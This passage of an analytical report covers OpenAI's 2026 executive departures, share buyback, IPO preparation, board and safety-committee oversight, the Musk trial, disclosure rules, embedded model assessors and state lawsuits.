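Nine other prominent leaders left between April and August: Peebles, Narayanan, Zoph, Simo, Heidecke, Bakalar, Dresser, Voss and Malone. None of them is known to have moved to a new post first, so three of the 12 departures fit the pattern. Malone came closest, because he kept his title while OpenAI put another manager above him and, according to TechRadar, essentially split his job among three executives.

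The insiders may also have noticed the pattern only because they were looking at people who had left. Scandinaro moved from Preparedness to a narrower research job in July and stayed. Turley moved from ChatGPT to business products in May and does not appear in the August lists of departures. With so many people changing jobs during the year, some were bound to leave soon afterward.

There are still good reasons for a company to use a post like Lightcap's. A chief operating officer knows customers and unfinished deals, and a few months in another job gives colleagues time to learn what he knows. Investors are less likely to panic over a change of role than over a sudden exit. The executive can look for other work without admitting he has lost his job. This doesn't prove that Altman and Lightcap had agreed in April that Lightcap would leave, but it would explain why neither was in a hurry.

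### How the share buyback made it easier to leave

Shortly before the August departures, OpenAI finished buying back almost $7 billion of shares from employees. According to 凤凰网科技, staff had been selling in recent months at a company valuation of $852 billion, and some received more than $10 million. Two people told the Financial Times that employees felt exhausted and frustrated by the constant reorganizations and saw the buyback as a way out.

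AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees typically earn over several years. Those who leave usually keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest. Until an IPO, though, someone with shares worth $10 million on paper may be unable to use them to buy a house.

OpenAI's buyback let some employees cash out sooner, at a price that looked reasonable at the time. If OpenAI had listed at $1 trillion, the figure Altman reportedly wanted, shares sold at the $852 billion valuation would have been worth about 17% more, ignoring any new shares issued in between. An exhausted employee could reasonably decide that a 17% gain was not worth another year of work. Selling looked less wise by November, when OpenAI was negotiating a valuation above $1.4 trillion, about 64% higher than the buyback valuation.

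The amounts were probably very uneven. Split equally among 4,500 employees, $7 billion is about $1.6 million each. At most 700 people could have received $10 million from this sale. Those who did were more likely to be senior or to have joined early, and they are the hardest to replace.

The buyback explains some of the departures better than others. Lightcap had been at OpenAI for eight years, Achiam for nearly nine and Heidecke for about five, so each had probably accumulated a lot of shares. Dresser, Voss and Bakalar had been there for less than a year and had much less time to earn any. Simo left because of her health. The buyback was therefore no more than a minor reason for most of the executives who left in August.

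A buyback can also persuade people to stay. Employees who can sell a few shares every year have less reason to move to a listed company such as Meta, where they can sell whenever they want. OpenAI may have arranged the sale partly for this reason. The effect depends on whether someone already wanted to leave, so the two people's remarks about exhaustion matter. The buyback made it easier for frustrated employees to leave, though it did not cause their frustration.

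### Whether this is normal before a listing

OpenAI presented the departures as part of streamlining the company before its IPO, and at least one investor with a large stake agreed. That investor told the Financial Times that it was not unusual to clean up an organization before a listing, because a company needs to know who its core people are. The investor said some people were leaving for health reasons and others as part of the clean-up. Other investors worried about the high turnover and a lack of strategic focus.

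Brockman said in a CNBC interview that the departures from OpenAI were not that unusual and only drew more scrutiny than those at other companies, according to *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (정, 2026). He is right about the scrutiny, since several newspapers reported the resignation of a regional sales chief, which few companies would see.

Outside observers were more concerned. 智东西 accepted that executives often leave technology companies just before an IPO, but wrote that the number of departures at OpenAI and the range of functions affected were rare even in Silicon Valley. *OpenAI's Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO*, from the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings, argued that replacing one executive can be healthy, but that rebuilding several layers of the same function before an IPO makes a company more likely to fail to carry out its plans. Its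 main example was sales, where Voss resigned shortly after OpenAI replaced Dresser. It also listed the leader of the robotics and consumer hardware group among the departures.

The number of exits depends on how senior someone has to be to count. Business Insider had counted 12 executives by mid-August, according to The Next Web, and 24matins wrote of more than a dozen by the end of the month. By July 13, before Lightcap, Dresser and Bakalar left, 智东西 had already counted 11 because it included project leaders such as the early Stargate managers.

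The 12 people who left were a small share of OpenAI's 4,500 employees but a large share of its leadership. The Information's chart of the organization showed just over 30 people with power in mid-July, after several of the exits. If OpenAI started the year with 40 people at that level, losing 12 would be a 30% loss in less than eight months. If it started with 60, the loss would be 20%. These figures are rough, since Business Insider and The Information may have used different definitions of leadership, but they make Brockman's "not that unusual" hard to accept for the top of the company.

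OpenAI already had high turnover before 2026. The Next Web noted that in 2025, the year after Murati's exit, the company lost its chief people officer and at least seven of its researchers went to Meta. 2026 was therefore less of a break with the past than it would have been at a company with stable management.

Some other AI companies also lost important people. Fortune reported that Murati's startup, Thinking Machines, had lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta shortly before Zoph returned to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, lost co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. Fortune also reported that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same week Lightcap announced his exit.

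These cases show how fierce the competition for AI talent was, but they differ from most of what happened at OpenAI. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence were small startups that could not match the pay of much richer companies, whereas OpenAI could. Most of the executives who left OpenAI in July and August did not go straight to a rival lab. Axios concluded that strategy was a bigger cause of OpenAI's changes than the movement of people between companies seen in the rest of the industry. Anthropic would be the closest comparison, as another large AI lab preparing an IPO. People moved in both directions between it and OpenAI, as Vallone and Scandinaro had.

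The timing of the reorganizations only partly fits the claim that OpenAI was tidying up for its IPO. A company has to describe its top executives in its prospectus, so it makes sense to settle who they are before filing. OpenAI submitted its draft on June 8, after eight of the 15 reorganizations and before the other seven. It could still revise the draft, and the IPO's delay gave it time to keep making changes, but ideally it would have finished reorganizing before it filed. 24matins wrote that companies often list about five months after filing confidentially and that SpaceX took less than two. OpenAI passed the five-month mark in November.

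A company that is tidying up should also reorganize each part roughly once. OpenAI changed the leadership of its computing organization in March, in the summer and in October, when it partly reversed the March change. The sales organization had four changes in about six months. Some of this was bad luck, because Simo fell ill, but the illness did not cause the repeated changes in computing. The investor's explanation fits individual decisions, such as hiring an experienced revenue chief, much better than it fits the year as a whole.

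Startups preparing to sell shares often hand daily management from their founders to people who have run large public companies, but OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Altman had begun to assemble a more professional executive team after 2023, but by August 2026 much of that team had gone and a co-founder was in charge of most daily operations. Fortune (2026) found that almost all of the powerful women OpenAI had hired over the previous two years had left, though it acknowledged that the upheaval affected men as well. Simo was the greatest loss for the IPO, but OpenAI still had Friar and had hired Rajic.

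## What the changes show about who oversees OpenAI

By October 2026, Altman and Brockman together ran nearly all of OpenAI. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group were the only people in the organization who could overrule Altman, and they had the legal power to block any of the year's 15 reorganizations. As far as the public record shows, no director commented on any of them, so outsiders can't tell how often the board questioned Altman and his deputies.

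### The directors in 2026

The Foundation started the year with eight directors and added three in the summer.

| Foundation director | Background | Role on the Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder of the AI company Sierra | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
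| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Director from July |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director from July |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist, chair of the safety committee | Non-voting observer |
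| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Non-voting observer |

In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) called the choice of Vélez and Vince the clearest governance signal so far that OpenAI was preparing to go public. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer and treasurer. That experience is useful for supervising a company that planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing.

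If nobody left the board during the year, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the Group's board, which they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance", and two boards with different members could block each other. But with so much overlap, one board is unlikely to catch the other's mistakes.

At least four of the independent directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince) also ran their own companies. This is common on corporate boards, but OpenAI changed its management about once every three weeks, which is a lot for a part-time director to follow.

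### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power on the board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Following the Preparedness Framework therefore doesn't entitle executives to release a model over the committee's objection.

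The committee may also have had a say in how OpenAI organized its safety teams. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, including its processes for developing models. OpenAI changed those processes when it put safety under the research organization in July, so the committee could have argued that the merger needed its approval. But the memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, which may have covered little more than approving releases. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee reviewed the merger.

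When deciding safety questions, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what a delay would cost shareholders. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called this rule and the committee's powers "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But the rule applies to directors, and Chen and Brockman, who were not directors, made many of the everyday decisions about how fast to train models and how to organize the people who test them.

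No public evidence shows that the committee stopped a release in 2026. OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the company and Jain gave the explanations, not Kolter. The committee may still have influenced releases, since executives are less likely to propose one that they expect it to reject, but outsiders cannot distinguish a committee with that influence from one that approves everything.

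When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Christiano's appointment is the best evidence from 2026 against Weissman's argument. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to the safety committee and praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". He kept a job at the US government's center for AI standards, where he agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His arrival gave the committee more expertise in the same summer that OpenAI moved its head of safety lower in the management hierarchy.

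### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI made its commitments to the two attorneys general in October 2025 in return for their agreement not to oppose the restructuring. Most of the commitments protect the Foundation's control of the business and contain little about who manages it.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to change who controls the Group, give the Group a new mission, weaken its own right to appoint the Group's directors, or move either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to review such a plan at the Foundation's expense. The Group also promised to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each organization.

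Neither state required notice of a new chief operating officer or a merger of safety teams. Delaware secured the right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but lawyers normally use that phrase for boards, voting rights and charters, so it probably doesn't cover a transfer of most daily operations to one executive.

California's regular meetings with OpenAI gave it a better opportunity to ask about the changes. Senior managers of the Group agreed to be available every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. If the state held all of these meetings, its lawyers could have asked about the April reshuffle within three months. The meetings are private, so it is unknown whether they did.

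OpenAI had until October 28, 2026, a year after the restructuring, to meet one commitment about its boards. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the Group's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition. California required one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, so California's wording, read literally, also required one of the original directors to leave the Group's board.

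No headline on the OpenAI Foundation's Danish news page, *Nyheder*, had announced such a move by early September. It may have happened later, or California may have accepted Christiano instead. The difference is small, and only the attorney general has both a reason and the authority to pursue this kind of detail. Any dispute would go to the state court in San Francisco.

### The board's silence about management

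The Foundation's public statements in 2026 were mostly about its charitable work. On March 24, the day Altman told staff that OpenAI was closing Sora, the board's chair published *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), which covered the Foundation's plans for its money, faster medical breakthroughs and other benefits of AI. The Foundation's later news covered grants to communities, public data for health, and AI forecasts for small farmers.

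Simo, Brockman, Chen or a spokesperson explained the reorganizations. OpenAI said little about them as a whole, and in late August it declined to discuss the wider changes with TechCrunch.

A board's silence about managers below the chief executive is normal. Directors usually leave those appointments to the chief executive and raise doubts in private, because doubting a manager publicly makes the job harder for everyone. In at least one reported challenge, which Quartz relayed in April, directors had questioned Altman's push for more data center capacity while growth was slowing.

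Still, the board had good reason to examine the pattern as well as each appointment. A chief executive isn't to blame for a deputy's illness, but directors can ask why Altman had turned to three deputies in 14 months and why so many other arrangements lasted only a few months. If they asked, they did not make the answer public.

### What would happen if Altman or Brockman left

OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to either man. The board may well have a succession plan, since many companies keep theirs private. It had a strong reason to prepare one after 2023, when its first choice to replace Altman lasted two days.

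Altman also faced some pressure in the spring. After The New Yorker published a long profile that revived questions about his trustworthiness, Peers suggested in The Information that OpenAI might be better off if he left.

Brockman would be the obvious person to take over, at least for a while, though most of his management duties were new to him. He had never run Chen and Pachocki's research organization at this size, and the board would have to decide whether to give it to him.

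Brockman was the directors' most likely replacement for Altman, but he might leave if they dismissed Altman, as he did when the board fired Altman in 2023. If Altman instead chose to go, he could spend months preparing Brockman to take over.

Brockman's departure alone would be easier for OpenAI to survive. Six executives under him ran the four product areas, sales and computing, so most of the daily work could continue. But Rajic and Ruddarraju were new to their jobs, and Altman would have to settle every dispute among the six himself or find a fourth deputy. Field said on The Verge's podcast that Altman may have learned from recent events and lawsuits that he isn't suited to leading many teams directly.

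### Whether a founder in charge helps

The best argument for Brockman's position is that it allowed faster decisions. Suppose a bank wants to buy Codex for 50,000 employees but needs a guarantee that it will always have enough computing power. Brockman oversaw the people who would sign the contract, adapt the product and supply the chips. In the spring, the same deal would have needed agreement among several executives, one of them on leave, who shared no boss except Altman.

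A founder can also drop a failing plan more easily, because employees are less likely to suspect him of not caring about the company. Brockman used his position this way when he replaced Dresser. He credited her with leading the revenue team "through a formative period", according to Axios, but argued that how OpenAI deployed its technology was changing fast and that Rajic could turn its lessons into "repeatable execution".

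The argument against this is that fewer people with an independent reason to object would handle the bank's contract. Simo had already run a public company, and Lightcap had worked with Altman for a decade, so both could disagree with a founder at little risk. Rajic owed his job to Brockman, and Ruddarraju was promoted in an organization that Brockman oversaw. They may be willing to argue with him, but they had less standing if he didn't want to listen.

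Field went further and said Altman had "cleaned out the board" and was surrounded by people who would support him. That seems too strong. Inside Philanthropy points out that D'Angelo, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, sits on the safety committee, and Christiano has no obvious reason to defer to Altman. Friar and Chen also remained outside Brockman's organization and could take objections straight to Altman.

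Speed is most valuable when a decision is easy to reverse. If Brockman merges two apps and customers hate the result, OpenAI can separate them again. It can't easily get out of a 15-year data center lease or take back a dangerous model after someone has misused it. Concentrated authority therefore suited OpenAI's products better than its data centers or its safety work, where the damage prevented by an objection could far outweigh the delay it caused.

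### What the Musk trial disclosed

The most detailed public evidence about OpenAI's governance in 2026 came from Elon Musk's lawsuit rather than the board. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich insiders.

According to Fortune (2026), the case depended on whether Altman's and Brockman's communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his money for a particular purpose. If so, the court also had to decide whether they broke it by restructuring OpenAI. Musk wanted up to $134 billion, which he said should go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and DW reported that he also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their roles. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control the company, according to ABC7 News'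 *Musk v. Altman*.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27 and lasted three weeks. Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman was not trustworthy. Molo then asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, and Altman answered, "I do not think so."

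Sutskever testified that he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This makes Altman's dismissal look less like a sudden panic and suggests that the board was slow to deal with a problem at least one director had already seen.

On another day, the jury heard from an expert on nonprofit governance, a director who had voted to remove Altman, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that each suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The evidence also included private texts, emails and Brockman's journal. KTVU's *Live updates* said these showed distrust and factions among the staff and the board.

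Unlike the anonymous sources for the reports about 2026, the witnesses gave their names and spoke under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. But many were chosen by lawyers for Musk, who owned a competing AI company, and they mostly described events from 2023 or earlier. Their testimony supports the view that OpenAI's directors had once found it hard to get reliable information from Altman, but it can't show whether the new board had the same trouble.

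On May 18, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) noted that the verdict form covered only the deadline, so the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. Musk announced an appeal.

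Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reported that the verdict removed a major obstacle to an IPO, but that analysts expected investors to look more closely at how Altman governs. OpenAI seems to have been confident of winning. Brockman's memo making him head of all products came out on May 15, the last working day before the verdict, when the court was still considering a request to remove him.

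### What a stock market listing would add

An IPO would give outsiders much more information about OpenAI's management, but hardly any say in it. The Foundation would still choose all the directors through its special shares. A shareholder who disliked Brockman's growing role could sell their shares or complain, and could sue if OpenAI had misled investors.

OpenAI would have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it began pitching the shares to investors. US securities rules would require the prospectus to describe the top executives' recent careers, the pay of the most important ones and any business dealings between them and the company. It would almost certainly list OpenAI's dependence on Altman and Brockman as a risk.

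The draft that OpenAI submitted in June probably named Simo and Dresser as executive officers. Within ten weeks, one had left and the other was leaving. Because the draft was confidential, OpenAI could correct it without investors seeing the original names.

Investors can sue a company and its directors over serious errors in a prospectus, so directors have a personal reason to check whether its description of management is accurate and likely to remain so.

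Stock exchanges also normally require most of a company's directors to be independent, and independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. They exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. OpenAI would probably qualify even though the Foundation owned only about a quarter of the shares, because the test depends on votes. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which supervises the accounts and the outside auditor. All of its members must be independent, although newly listed companies get up to a year to comply fully.

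OpenAI could gain less from the exemption than most controlled companies do, because it had already promised the California Attorney General that most of the Group's directors would be independent, and that only independent directors would sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Those promises would still apply if the exchange's rules did not. However, the Group's own board decides which of its members count as independent, which weakens the promises.

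### How investors would have learned of Dresser's exit

A public company must report the departure of certain executives within four business days. The rule covers the chief executive, president, finance chief, chief accounting officer and chief operating officer, and any other executive on the company's latest list of its best-paid officers. If OpenAI had been public, the rule would have covered only some of its leadership changes in 2026.

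| Change in 2026 | Would a listed company have had to report it within four business days? |
|---|---|
| Lightcap stops being chief operating officer | Yes |
| Brockman takes over all products | No, since he was already president |
| Glaese is placed above the safety teams | No |
| Dresser leaves | Only if she was on the list of best-paid officers |
| Malone begins reporting to Katti | No |

Dresser could well have been on that list, because it counts the full value of shares granted during the year, and companies often give new executives a large grant when they join.

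The deadline would have run from the day she learned of the decision or gave notice herself. The Information reported that Brockman called her in August, but the exact date is not public. OpenAI announced her exit on Thursday, August 13. If Brockman called on or after Friday, August 7, the announcement would have met the deadline, and a listing would not have made the news public any sooner. If he called earlier that week, investors would have heard up to six days sooner.

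Investors would not have learned much more about why Dresser left. A company has to report that an executive is leaving and when, but not why. OpenAI could have filed two sentences about a transition, and Dresser could still have described the exit on LinkedIn as her own decision. Investors would have found The Information's account of the phone call as valuable as everyone else did.

The rules are stricter for directors. If one resigns over a disagreement about how a company is run, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. D'Angelo could therefore force the company to disclose a dispute by resigning from the Group's board, but Kolter is only an observer there, so the rule would be least useful to the directors with the clearest responsibility for safety.

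### Evaluators and state lawsuits

OpenAI accepted more outside scrutiny of its models in the fall. In November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to act as "embedded" assessors, outside organizations that work inside the company within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors can publish their own findings, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

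Embedded assessors can see what a part-time director would probably miss, such as whether staff stop a training run when a monitor sounds an alarm. But they have no authority over managers, and they depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI had dismissed its technical contact for METR weeks earlier, and whatever the reason, employees might now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

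State governments, unlike assessors, can force OpenAI to answer. Florida sued the company in June, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported their allegation that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI pointed to its protections for young users and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

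California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This case is more closely related to the reorganizations than the suits about ChatGPT are, because employees had warned executives about security before the attack, and OpenAI changed the leadership of its safety teams in the same month. To show that the attack was foreseeable, California will probably want to know who received those warnings and who had the authority to stop the tests.

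A lawsuit lets the state demand internal messages and question executives under oath, as Musk's lawyers did. If the case gets that far, the public may learn more about what OpenAI's directors knew in the summer of 2026 than the board has volunteered, though probably not before an IPO in 2027.
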